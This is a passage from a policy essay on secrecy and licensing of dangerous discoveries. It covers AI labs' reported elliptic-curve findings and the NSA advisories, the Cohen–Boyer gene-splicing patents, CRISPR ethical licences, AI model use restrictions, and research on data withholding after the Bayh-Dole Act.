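The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two American notices. Both can be right if the attack is so expensive that only governments could use it. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, did not expect that criminals could exploit the discovery. A stolen bank password is useless once its owner changes it, but a diplomatic message may need to stay secret for 30 years, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The cost explanation fits all five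 statements, but none of the agencies has confirmed it.

### What outsiders worked out

The NSA told operators which algorithms to look for, without saying which were broken. Within hours, Valsorda (2026) noticed in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the list included every elliptic curve except two of the larger ones, and left out RSA. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the notices mentioned no advance in quantum computing.

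This inference was clever but uncertain. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving one off its approved list does not mean it is insecure. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi added that the agency had dropped P-256, the best-known 256-bit curve, a decade earlier. But on 3 December Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Four days later, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarised a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the flaw was in elliptic-curve cryptography.

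Cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack on it is faster than its design was meant to allow, even if nobody could carry the attack out. If an attack on P-256 took 2<sup>100</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>128</sup>, a computer doing a trillion steps a second would still need about 40 billion years to finish. If the attack took 2<sup>64</sup> steps, the same computer would finish in about seven months. Nobody outside the group keeping the attack secret knows which of these is closer to the truth.

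The agencies' vagueness probably helped attackers more than defenders. An attacker can start investigating 256-bit curves because of a well-argued blog post, and loses only some time if the post is wrong. A hospital can't easily justify replacing its equipment because of a blog post. By 4 December, Google's Chrome team had announced that it would stop trusting certain P-256 keys in March 2027, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Smaller organisations had less expertise and more reason to wait for an official answer.

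Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, made the confusion worse by writing that his company had received a briefing, that it was "a big deal", and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that he then backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the notices and that the switch was a strategic priority, not an emergency.

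Soghoian objected that the experts who could explain the problem had promised to keep quiet, leaving everyone else to rely on hints. He worried about a repeat of the Y2K upgrades, which fixed how computers would handle dates from 2000 onward, but this time without years of planning and testing. Replacing encryption in a hurry can take important systems offline. The agencies could have reduced this risk by naming the affected algorithms while still hiding the attack, especially once outsiders had made a good guess.

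### Bitcoin falls

Bitcoin's signatures rely on a 256-bit elliptic curve. The price of bitcoin closed near $59,600 on 1 December, the day before the government's announcement. By the afternoon of 5 December, it had fallen by more than a quarter, to about $43,200.

The timing suggests that the warnings contributed, but it doesn't show how much. Other news may have affected the price, and traders who had borrowed money may have had to sell once it started falling. The reaction to the labs' joint statement is slightly better evidence because it was so fast. According to The Rupture Brief, the price rose about 3% within three minutes of the statement, though it lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Traders were evidently paying attention to the subject, but their reaction is weak evidence of whether anyone can break Bitcoin.

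The fall does show that such a secret can be worth a lot of money, because anyone who knew about the announcement in advance could have bet against Bitcoin. There is no evidence that anyone did, but a lab that briefs dozens of people about a finding like this should expect some to be tempted to trade on it.

### Would slower research help?

The labs defended their code-breaking tests by citing Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but argues that slowing the research itself would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial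 interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

Slowing down was a real possibility. The Information reported on 30 November that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, saying a breakthrough could "melt the internet". In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the NSA's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

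The two discoveries support Goldwasser's argument only in part. They suggest that a lab with a good enough model can find these weaknesses without help. But Anthropic and OpenAI are unusually similar, and both used models that no one else had access to. Other groups may be many months behind. A pause at the two leading labs could delay an adversary who depends on copying their methods, stealing their models or waiting for a release. It is therefore much safer to claim that a pause won't prevent rediscovery than that it won't delay it.

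The better argument for continuing is that defenders need the warning more than attackers need the help. If neither lab had looked, elliptic curves would have been just as weak, and most organisations would still be planning to replace them slowly. An adversary who found the weakness first would have had no reason to tell anyone. A pause would make sense only if it delayed attackers more than it delayed the switch to new cryptography, which I doubt.

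The Rupture Brief pointed out that the labs were using an argument for open research to defend keeping findings secret. This is a fair criticism of the joint statement's tone, but Goldwasser explicitly allows for both openness and secrecy. The labs' new safeguards are harder to reconcile with her argument. Both labs said they were making their models less likely to help develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless they make exceptions, this will also stop outside cryptographers from using the models to test it.

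### How long can two labs keep the same secret?

According to the New York Times report, Anthropic made its discovery in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. If so, OpenAI probably had most of the result between a few days and two months after Anthropic did. "Reproduced" could mean that OpenAI had heard that a weakness existed, in which case the example is better evidence about rumours than about independent rediscovery. The labs said only that they found the weaknesses separately.

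A simple model shows why a second discovery so soon is worrying. Suppose *k* other groups are capable of finding the weakness, each takes *m* months on average, and each is equally likely to succeed in any month. Then

expected months until somebody else finds it = *m* / *k*

If each rival group would take a year on average to make the same discovery, the secret would last an expected 12 months with one rival and two months with six. With *k* rivals who each take *m* months on average, the chance that the secret survives for *t* months is e<sup>−*kt*/*m*</sup>. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems by the middle of 2027, about eight months after October. The secret would have a 26% chance of lasting that long with two capable groups still looking, and a 2% chance with six.

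These numbers are only illustrative, and they treat the groups as independent. In reality, the groups read the same papers and hear the same rumours, so their discoveries tend to come close together. They may also have learned where to look from the NSA's list. But a second discovery by a friendly lab does not give the attack to hostile groups. OpenAI reported its finding to the government and otherwise kept quiet, so secrecy was still protecting people after two labs had the attack.

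The labs don't know whether a third group has it too. Soghoian asks whether the NSA found the weaknesses years ago and kept them for spying. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. Reporting such a discovery only to a government is also a problem, because the agency that receives it may want other people to keep using the weak cryptography. A lab should therefore make sure that somebody whose job is purely defensive also knows.

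### Three rules compared

The three disclosures had very different results.

| Question | Google, March | Anthropic, July | Anthropic and OpenAI, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did the discovery stay contained? | A few days | Until July, by choice | The methods were still secret in early December, but outsiders guessed the target within hours |
| Who obtained it anyway? | Other researchers | Nobody had to, since Anthropic published it | Each lab found weaknesses separately, and other finders may be keeping quiet |
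| How much did the rule hinder protective work? | Slightly, because outsiders could not check or improve the algorithm | Hardly at all | Substantially, because most defenders did not know what to replace first |
| Did it change the holder's purpose? | No sign of it | No sign of it | Too early to tell |

The last answer deserves some suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI now know more than almost anyone else about where the internet's cryptography is weak, and they share that knowledge with an intelligence agency. They could replace their own vulnerable systems first, while competitors had to guess where the weaknesses were. There is no evidence that either lab withheld the findings for this reason, and both urged everyone else to switch. But a good relationship with them becomes more valuable the longer they keep the secret.

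The December disclosure also lacks the last step of coordinated disclosure, an agreed date for telling the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said what would end their secrecy, whereas most of the wartime secrecy orders ended with the war. A date in mid-2027 would suit the labs, but Britain's deadline for its most important systems is three and a half years later.

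## The gene-splicing patents and licences with safety conditions

The owner of a discovery can also license it on condition that licensees use it safely. Stanford University and the University of California planned to do this with gene splicing, the method that started the biotechnology industry. They licensed it to hundreds of companies and earned a great deal of money, but the safety condition had little effect.

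### How gene splicing came to have an owner

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found a practical way to copy chosen genes in bacteria. An enzyme from Boyer's laboratory cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves ends that stick to other pieces cut the same way. Researchers use it to open a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, then insert a gene from another organism and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the new gene and may also make the protein that the gene codes for. Bacteria grown in vats can produce human insulin this way.

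The method, called *recombinant DNA*, could also put dangerous genes into bacteria. In July 1974 Cohen and Boyer signed a public letter asking scientists to halt the riskiest experiments. A month earlier, Cohen had sent Stanford's licensing office a formal description of the invention.

Niels Reimers, who ran the office, had read about the work in the New York Times. Cohen at first wanted no patents. In a 1997 interview, *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*, Reimers said he told Cohen that no company would pay to develop a drug without protection from competitors, and that a licence could require companies to follow safety guidelines. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) adds a third argument, that universities should not leave all the profits from their research to private industry.

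American law gave inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, and Stanford applied on 4 November 1974, a week before the deadline. Many other countries allowed no grace period, so publishing the paper in 1973 had already forfeited patent rights there.

### A cheap licence for any company

Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and the company asked Stanford for an exclusive licence covering a huge class of proteins. Reimers refused. He usually gave exclusive licences, because a company needs a reason to invest in an undeveloped invention, but he thought everyone should have access to a tool as basic as gene splicing.

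The Patent Office granted the first patent in December 1980, and the next year Stanford offered licences to all companies. Licensees paid $10,000 to sign, at least $10,000 a year, and a royalty that depended on what they sold. Reimers recalled charging 10% on a modified organism and 0.5% on a finished product such as a drug. Nonprofit laboratories could use the method in research without paying.

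Seventy-three companies signed by an early deadline in December 1981, and the total eventually reached 468. *The story of the Cohen–Boyer patents* (Bera, 2009) reports that the two universities had earned $255 million by the end of 2001. Licensees had sold more than $35 billion of products, so the universities received about 0.7% of sales. One Stanford graduate wrote to ask why the university charged so little when it could dominate the industry. Reimers knew that the patent might not survive a court challenge, and at these prices a licence cost companies less than a lawsuit. Stanford set aside money for lawsuits but settled every dispute informally.

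The licences probably did little to spread the method. *GEN*, a biotechnology trade publication, reported in 1981 that almost anyone could use it without a licence until Stanford announced its terms (recalled in GEN 2011). *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?* argues that industry would have adopted gene splicing without any patent, since companies rushed to use it without exclusive rights. If so, the licences mainly worked as a small tax that paid for university research. The safety condition was the best remaining argument that they also protected the public.

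### Using a licence to fill a gap in the law

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA. The guidelines required physical containment, such as sealed laboratories for the riskiest work, and biological containment, such as weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the lab. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that they bind institutions that receive federal money for such research but lack the force of regulation. A company using its own money could ignore them. Several members of Congress introduced bills to cover everyone, but none passed.

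Stanford thought its patent could help with safety. A confidential draft of its licensing plan described the possible risks as ranging "from innocuous to cataclysmic" (Reimers, 1976, *Letter from Niels Reimers to Recombinant DNA Process File S74 43*). When scientists at a meeting at MIT in June 1976 criticised the patent, Cohen answered that Stanford would require companies to obey the guidelines. Reimers had claimed less for patents in 1974, when he told NIH that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists, not patent rights.

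Stanford asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for its opinion, and NIH consulted scientists, companies and other agencies. Most supported using licences to extend the guidelines to industry, though companies had reservations about compulsory compliance. *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed under DHEW Support* (NIH, 1977) called the approach awkward at best and "not an adequate substitute for legislation". The Justice Department wanted the government to own such inventions outright.

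In March 1978, NIH's director told a Senate subcommittee that universities could keep their patents, but that NIH would amend its agreements with them to ensure that licensees met the containment standards whenever they made or used recombinant DNA (Fredrickson, 1978, *Statement on Patent Policy*). NIH would thus use its funding to bind universities, which would bind companies through their licences.

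Someone still had to check whether the company complied. Reimers recalled drafting a clause that required licensees to follow the guidelines and send NIH evidence of compliance. But NIH did not want to become an enforcement agency, so he weakened the clause. In the final version, he said, companies would "make efforts to follow the safety guidelines, or something like that". He was speaking from memory about two decades later, but his account fits the difficulties that NIH's advisers had predicted.

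### Was the condition ever enforced?

Stanford is not known to have refused or withdrawn a licence for safety reasons. Perhaps every company complied, but nobody inspected them, so the lack of reported violations is weak evidence that they did.

The condition also came too late. Scientists worried most between 1974 and 1978, when Stanford had no patent to license. By the time it had one, NIH was abandoning most of the rules that the first licensees promised to make efforts to follow. LeRoy Walters, a former member of NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that NIH relaxed the guidelines rapidly in the early 1980s and by about 1982 had left what remained of them to local institutions.

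Companies did cooperate with NIH, but apparently not because of the licences. Genentech and the drugmaker Eli Lilly voluntarily sent proposals to NIH's advisory committee. The NIH guidelines had already influenced Genentech's plans. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the strictest containment, so Boyer arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene instead. This avoided the risk of copying unknown fragments of human or viral DNA, which the guidelines were meant to prevent. Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, three years before Stanford offered its first licence.

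NIH had more power over people who needed its grants. In 1977 scientists at UCSF used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the results for a month after learning of the mistake. They eventually destroyed the material, and the university investigated after rumours spread. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA tried an unauthorised gene treatment on one patient in Israel and another in Italy. NIH imposed penalties on Cline's existing grants and made new ones harder to get for three years. An American patent would have had no force in either country, but NIH still had power over Cline because Cline wanted American funding.

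Recombinant DNA turned out not to pose unique dangers, as Walters notes, so the weak clause did no known harm. It might have done a great deal of harm if the early fears had been right.

### Crops, gene drives and "ethical licences"

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, revived the idea for *CRISPR*, a method that cuts DNA at a sequence the user chooses. In 2016 it licensed its agricultural patents to the seed company Monsanto, but barred it from making sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy again every year, and from developing tobacco products for sale. Monsanto also could not create *gene drives*, genetic changes that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so that a few released animals or plants could alter a whole wild population. The Broad applies the same limits to its other agricultural licences.

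*The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) argued that a patent holder could restrict controversial uses through such licences while society was still debating them. A contract can take effect long before Congress agrees on a law. The Broad's limits are also easier to check than Stanford's, because anyone can buy a seed and test whether its offspring grow, but Stanford would have had to inspect a company's laboratories.

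In *Nature* in 2018, the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy argued that governments should use the patent system to regulate gene editing. Government rules would be more legitimate than the Broad's licence conditions, since voters never chose the Broad to decide which crops are acceptable. They would also be more durable, because a private owner can quietly drop a condition that becomes expensive. But governments had moved slowly, and a temporary private rule may be better than none.

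No licensee is known to have broken the Broad's conditions, but this is weak evidence that the conditions work, because they forbid things Monsanto already had little reason to do. Monsanto had promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, and a seed company has little use for a plant that spreads without anyone buying seed.

The people most interested in gene drives were academics, whom the agricultural licences did not cover. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a CRISPR gene drive to wipe out caged populations of mosquitoes, hoping eventually to control malaria. That November, He Jiankui announced in China that twins had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A Chinese court later jailed him for practising medicine illegally, under criminal law that applied to him whether or not he had signed a licence.

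### A patent would tell rivals how the method works

Suppose the lab in the opening example wants to license its cheaper way of training AI models, and to require every licensee to test its models for dangerous abilities. It could start by applying for a patent, but it would have to explain the method well enough for a skilled engineer to use it, and the Patent Office would normally publish the explanation after 18 months. Reimers reassured scientists who were worried about openness by calling a patent "an ultimate publication", but publication is a serious drawback for a lab that fears what others will do with the information.

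Competitors in countries where the lab has no patent could then use the method for free. Reimers faced a similar problem, since a company could make a drug abroad with the patented process and sell it in the United States. His lawyers advised that the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, could block the imports. An AI lab would get less help from the commission, because an American appeals court ruled in 2015 that its power covers physical goods and not digital files sent from abroad. The same court had ruled in 2003 that a patent's owner cannot stop the import of information produced with the patented method. A company such as Moonshot could probably train a model in China with the lab's method and sell the model's answers to Americans.

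The lab could also seek a Chinese patent, but it would still have to find out who was using the method. Stanford could see which companies were selling insulin made by bacteria, but a finished AI model usually shows little about how it was trained, and developers keep their training runs private. The lab might find out from a careless paper or a former employee. A court could order a rival to hand over its records, but the lab would first need good reason to suspect that rival.

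American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas. In April 2025 an appeals court threw out several patents that applied ordinary machine learning to television schedules. That September, the Patent Office was more favourable to DeepMind's application for a way to train a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. A real improvement in training can therefore qualify for a patent, but getting one would probably take a long time. Stanford waited six years for its first gene-splicing patent, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and December 2026.

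### Why a secret is hard to sell

The lab could instead keep the method secret and sell it under contract, but it would then face *Arrow's information paradox*, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without knowing what it is, and once they know it, they no longer need to pay for it.

A non-disclosure agreement is the usual answer, but a large AI company may refuse to sign one. Its own researchers could be working on the same idea, and if they later used it, the lab might accuse the company of theft. The lab could demonstrate the method without explaining it, for example by training a model for the company at a tenth of the usual price. That would prove the saving is real, but it has the same weakness as Google's zero-knowledge proof, because it would also encourage the company to look for the method itself.

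Even a successful sale creates another group of people who know the secret. If a lab had 468 licensees, as Stanford did, and each had a 99% chance of keeping the method secret, the chance that none would leak it would be less than 1%. With five licensees, it would be 95%. A secret licence can therefore work for a few trusted partners, but that is close to restricting access and charging a fee for it.

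A patent avoids the paradox because the owner can explain the idea to everyone and still demand payment. This worked well for Stanford, which wanted companies to use gene splicing, but it doesn't help a lab that mainly wants to stop the wrong people from learning something.

Selling access to a model is much easier. Customers can test the model on the lab's servers without receiving its weights, so they can judge its value before paying and still need the lab afterward.

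### AI licences that forbid harm

Many developers who release a model's weights attach a list of forbidden uses. In 2022 the makers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted versions of a Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL. These licences forbid, among other things, exploiting children, spreading falsehoods to harm people, and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who modifies the model and passes it on must include the same restrictions.

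McDuff and colleagues found in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) that by the end of 2023 about 40,000 software or model repositories had licences restricting how they may be used. This shows that developers like the idea, or at least copied the licence of the model they started from, but it is little evidence of whether users obey the restrictions.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt and colleagues audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects to see what happened to licence terms when developers reused models. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, the application's developers had dropped restrictive terms by choosing a more permissive licence. Most had probably not read the terms carefully, and dropping a clause is different from using a model to hurt someone. But people who use or build on the application then never see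 the restriction.

Meta's licence for its Llama models bans military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little about it, since the researchers already had the weights. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. After that, the ban mainly stopped people who were willing to comply with it and were not working for the American military.

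Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sued for money or a court order to enforce these terms. They doubt that developers would win. A licence normally permits a use that the owner could otherwise forbid, usually under copyright. But copyright protects human expression, and a model's weights are numbers that a computer calculated. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, a developer may have to rely on contract law, and a contract doesn't bind someone who got the file from somebody else.

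Some leading developers have since dropped such restrictions. DeepSeek banned military and other harmful uses of its V3 model in December 2024, but released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under another permissive licence, with a short policy that was mostly a request to obey the law. Shorter terms are more honest if nobody will enforce the longer ones, but they also remove a reason for cautious companies to hold back.

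Developers have enforced their terms more successfully when the model stayed on their own servers. In early 2025, Microsoft publicly named several people it accused of using stolen customer credentials to bypass the safeguards on its AI service and make harmful images. Microsoft had cancelled the credentials and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used. It relied on computer-crime law as well as its own terms, and it had records of what the group had done.

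Server records don't prevent every violation. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing model, and Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing so. Even if Anthropic closed the accounts, it could not recover the answers Claude had already given.

### Which discoveries a licence can govern

A company that cares only about money will obey a condition when

*p* × *L* > *g*

where *p* is the chance that the owner will detect a violation and act on it, *L* is what the company would then lose, and *g* is what it gains by cheating. If a safety test costs $2 million and losing the licence would cost $50 million, the company should run the test as long as *p* is above 4%. That is a low bar for a product on open sale. For a private training run, *p* could easily be below 4%, and then even a fairly harsh penalty would not be enough. A criminal or a hostile army may not care about losing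 a licence anyway.

The value of *L* also depends on the alternatives. No biotechnology company could easily replace gene splicing, but a customer who loses access to one AI model can often switch to another that is nearly as good.

| What the lab licenses | Can it see violations? | Can it stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| A secret training method | Rarely | Only through the courts, after the user has learned the method |
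| A patented training method | Rarely | Only through the courts, in countries where it has a patent |
| Model weights | Only if users reveal what they are doing | Perhaps through the courts, but users keep their copies |
| Access to a model on its own servers | Often | Yes, by closing the account |

Licences therefore suit a discovery that the lab can sell as a service to customers who have a reputation to protect and would find it hard to go elsewhere. Project Glasswing fits this description fairly well, since its members were known organisations using a model that Anthropic could turn off. The cheaper training method does not fit it, so if the lab wants licensees to test their models for dangerous abilities, it would do better to ask for a law requiring the tests, as NIH's advisers concluded about gene splicing in 1977.

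### Sixteen years of licences

Stanford's licences did not stop gene splicing from spreading and were not meant to. Cohen and Boyer had published the method in 1973, a year before the patent application, and Stanford licensed it from 1981 until the patents expired in December 1997. The safety condition placed meaningful requirements on licensees for perhaps a year or two of that time.

Companies abroad could use the method without paying, unless they wanted to sell the results in the United States. American companies had also used it freely before 1981. The Broad's conditions did not apply to the academics who built gene drives, and people who ignore the terms attached to AI weights have still been able to get the models.

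The patents seem to have done little harm to protective research, because scientists could read them and nonprofit laboratories could use the method for free. They mostly damaged trust. Two of Cohen and Boyer's co-authors, John Morrow and Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims to the invention. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who was organising a 1975 conference on the dangers of recombinant DNA, feared that news of the patent would disrupt the discussion. Reimers reported that colleagues were concerned about how it would look for Stanford to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow".

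The income did change some people's attitudes. Robert Rosenzweig, a Stanford vice president, had defended the patent partly by saying that no faculty member would get rich from it. His memo, *Office Memo from Robert M. Rosenzweig* (1976), named the university, its medical school and the departments involved as the beneficiaries. Cohen had given up any personal share after colleagues criticised the patent, but according to Reimers, he decided to take the money in about 1983 or 1984.

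## University ownership of inventions after the Bayh-Dole Act

Stanford and the University of California needed NIH's agreement before they could license gene splicing. President Jimmy Carter signed the Bayh-Dole Act in December 1980, ten days after the Patent Office granted the first of their patents. The Act lets all American universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal research money.

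Universities exist to teach and to add to public knowledge, and the Act let them own and license inventions from federally funded research. Researchers have since spent decades measuring whether this made scientists more secretive, held up other people's work or changed what scientists chose to study, but nobody has studied an AI lab nearly as closely.

### From a laboratory result to a licence

Before the Act, the agency that funded research usually owned any resulting invention, unless it had a special agreement with the university. Supporters of the Act complained that the government had licensed fewer than 5% of its roughly 28,000 patents. This was a little unfair, because many of those patents covered inventions that defense contractors had already declined to own. But the supporters' basic argument was reasonable. The Congressional Research Service (2012) notes that research accounts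 for only about a quarter of the cost of bringing a product to market. A company that has to pay for the rest wants some protection from competitors, and a university that expects royalties has a reason to look for such a company.

In return, the university has three main duties, according to the law firm Volpe Koenig's *After 43 Years the Bayh-Dole Act Still Reigns Over US Government-Funded Innovations*. It must report the invention to the agency, decide whether to keep ownership and, if it does, apply for a patent. The government can use the invention for free. The university must share its royalties with the inventors and spend the rest on research or education. The U.S. Code's *Patent Rights in Inventions Made with Federal Assistance* (2012) also gives agencies *march-in rights*, which let them force a university to license an invention to somebody else, for instance if nobody is developing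 it. As of 2023, no agency had used this power.

Most research universities manage inventions through a *technology transfer office*. A researcher with a promising result describes it on a form, and the office's staff check whether it is new, who paid for it and whether a company might want it. If they go ahead, they try to file for a patent before the researcher publishes, because publishing first can forfeit patent rights in much of the world, as it did for Cohen and Boyer. Then they look for a company, negotiate a licence and divide the income, often roughly in thirds among the inventors, their department and the university. Most offices earn less than they cost to run, and a few valuable drugs and research tools bring in most of the money.

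*Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) reports that American universities received 434 patents in 1983 and 3,259 in 2003. The Act was only one cause of the increase, since biotechnology was growing quickly and the Supreme Court had just allowed patents on living organisms. Center Forward's *Bayh-Dole March-In Rights*, which is very favorable to the law, reports that universities signed 9,884 licences and launched 998 companies in 2022.

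Congress designed this process to get inventions out of the laboratory. An agency may keep ownership in exceptional circumstances, but the Act doesn't require anyone to ask whether an invention is dangerous. UNeMed, a university licensing office, reproduces the Act's statement of policy in its *Section by Section Analysis of the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980* (2026). The statement's one warning is that universities should promote free enterprise "without unduly encumbering future research and discovery".

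### How often scientists refuse to share

Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) surveyed 2,167 life scientists at the 50 universities that received the most NIH money. About a fifth of them, 410 people, had delayed publishing a result for more than six months at least once in the previous three years. The most common reason, given by 46% of the 410, was to allow time for a patent application. About 31% wanted to protect a scientific lead, and 28% wanted to slow the spread of undesired results. Krimsky (2018), a critic of commercial influence on science, highlighted the last finding in a lecture.

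Scientists who had commercialised their research had about three times the odds of a long delay. This doesn't prove that commercialisation caused the delays, because people who start companies may differ from their colleagues in ways a survey can't record. Blumenthal and colleagues concluded that withholding was not widespread but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial scientists.

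Five years later, Eric Campbell and colleagues reported a survey of 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists, described in Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). Of the geneticists who had asked another academic for data, details or materials behind a published paper, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, although scientists had refused only about 10% of all such requests. The two figures are consistent because, if each request has a 10% chance of refusal, someone who makes six requests has a 1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 47%, chance of at least one refusal.

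Two later surveys gave different figures. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* covers doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in 2003, and HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports another study that Blumenthal led.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and colleagues, 1997 | 2,167 life scientists | 20% had delayed a paper by more than six months, and 9% had refused to share with another academic |
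| Campbell and colleagues, 2002 | 1,240 geneticists | 47% of those who asked had met a refusal, and 12% had refused somebody |
| *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* | 1,077 trainees in the life sciences | 23% had met a refusal over published work, and 8% had refused somebody |
| HealthDay's report on Blumenthal's later study | More than 1,800 life scientists | 44% of geneticists and 32% of the others had withheld data |

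The figures differ mainly because they come from different questions. The 44% includes mild forms of withholding, such as keeping quiet about unpublished work in conversation, while the 9% covers only outright refusals. People are probably also more likely to remember someone else's refusal than their own, and one popular scientist can turn away dozens of colleagues.

Geneticists who had refused a request most often told Campbell's team that providing the material was too much effort (80%), or that they were protecting a junior colleague's chance to publish (64%) or their own (53%). Fewer cited commercial value or the demands of industrial sponsors. About a third of the geneticists surveyed thought that sharing had declined over the previous decade, and 14% thought it had increased. None of these surveys goes back before 1980, so they can't show how much secrecy the Bayh-Dole Act added.

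Staff at a safety-focused lab would have the same ordinary motives. If they may withhold dangerous results, some will eventually withhold a result that is only embarrassing, or that they want to exploit first, and they may sincerely believe it is dangerous. Conjecture's policy was vulnerable to this because it made secrecy easier to request than to refuse. A lab could reduce the problem by requiring a written explanation of the danger and showing it to someone with no stake in the project.

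### Patents block less than missing materials

Patents, the main worry of the Bayh-Dole Act's critics, turned out to matter less in university laboratories than scientists' refusals to share materials. In *Where excludability matters* (2007), John Walsh, Wesley Cohen and Charlene Cho surveyed 507 academic biomedical researchers about whether they could get what they needed from others. Only about 1% said that somebody else's patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned a project because of one. But other scientists had turned down roughly a fifth of their most recent requests for materials such as cell lines.

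Scientists were more likely to refuse a request for material when they were competing with the scientist who asked, when the material was expensive to provide, when they had a history of commercial activity and when the material was itself a drug. Cohen and Walsh concluded that scientists exclude one another mainly through secrecy and by withholding materials, and rarely through patents. This makes sense because scientists can't run an experiment without the materials it requires, whereas few academics check whether a patent covers their experiment and few companies sue universities over basic research.

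Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Choice Patents*, Herder (2012) notes that citation studies in genetics suggest that patents reduce the use of knowledge, while surveys suggest that scientists carry on unhindered. Surveys can cover projects that ran into trouble, but they miss projects that nobody started because the area looked legally complicated. Citation studies may pick up those abandoned ideas, but they can't easily show whether the patent put people off or whether its owner was also refusing to share materials.

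In AI, a training method described in a paper is like the knowledge in these studies, and a model's weights, training data and code are like the cell lines. A lab that wants to slow follow-on work would therefore achieve more by withholding the weights, data and code than by patenting the method, unless the method is easy to reproduce from a description.

### Three occasions when access changed

Surveys depend on people's memories. Economists have also looked for cases where an outside event suddenly opened access to a discovery, to compare what happened before and after.

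In 1988 Harvard patented a mouse engineered to develop cancer and licensed it exclusively to the chemical company DuPont. DuPont also controlled a method for switching off genes in chosen tissues of a mouse. The company demanded a share of income from later discoveries and limited scientists' freedom to pass the mice to colleagues. In the late 1990s NIH negotiated agreements that let academics use and share both kinds of mice much more easily for noncommercial research.

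In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) linked engineered mice to the papers that first described them, then counted later research that cited those papers. The NIH agreements covered only some of the mice. Research on those mice grew significantly more than research on the others, so the agreements were probably responsible. The growth came mainly from scientists exploring a wider range of ideas, and new researchers also entered the field. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, so weaker control did not discourage people from inventing them.

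In the second case, the private company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA in the late 1990s. The public project put its data online for anyone to use. Celera let academics look at its sequences but restricted redistribution and charged companies for commercial use. Williams explains in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that a gene Celera sequenced first stayed under these terms for up to two years, until the public project sequenced it again and released it.

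Williams (2013) compared later research and medical tests on genes Celera had held with those on genes that had always been public. Celera's terms reduced follow-on work by 20–30%. Because the public project might have reached the most interesting genes first, Williams also tracked individual genes over time, and found that work on Celera's genes picked up once they became public. But years later, they had still not caught up with the genes that had always been public. A researcher who starts on a public gene builds up tools and knowledge about it, and has little reason to switch when another gene becomes public.

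Celera enforced its terms by contract and did not need patents. In a separate 2019 study, Williams and Bhaven Sampat compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications on human genes and found that the patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on work. This agrees with Walsh, Cohen and Cho, and suggests that the practical terms of access matter more than whether a property right exists.

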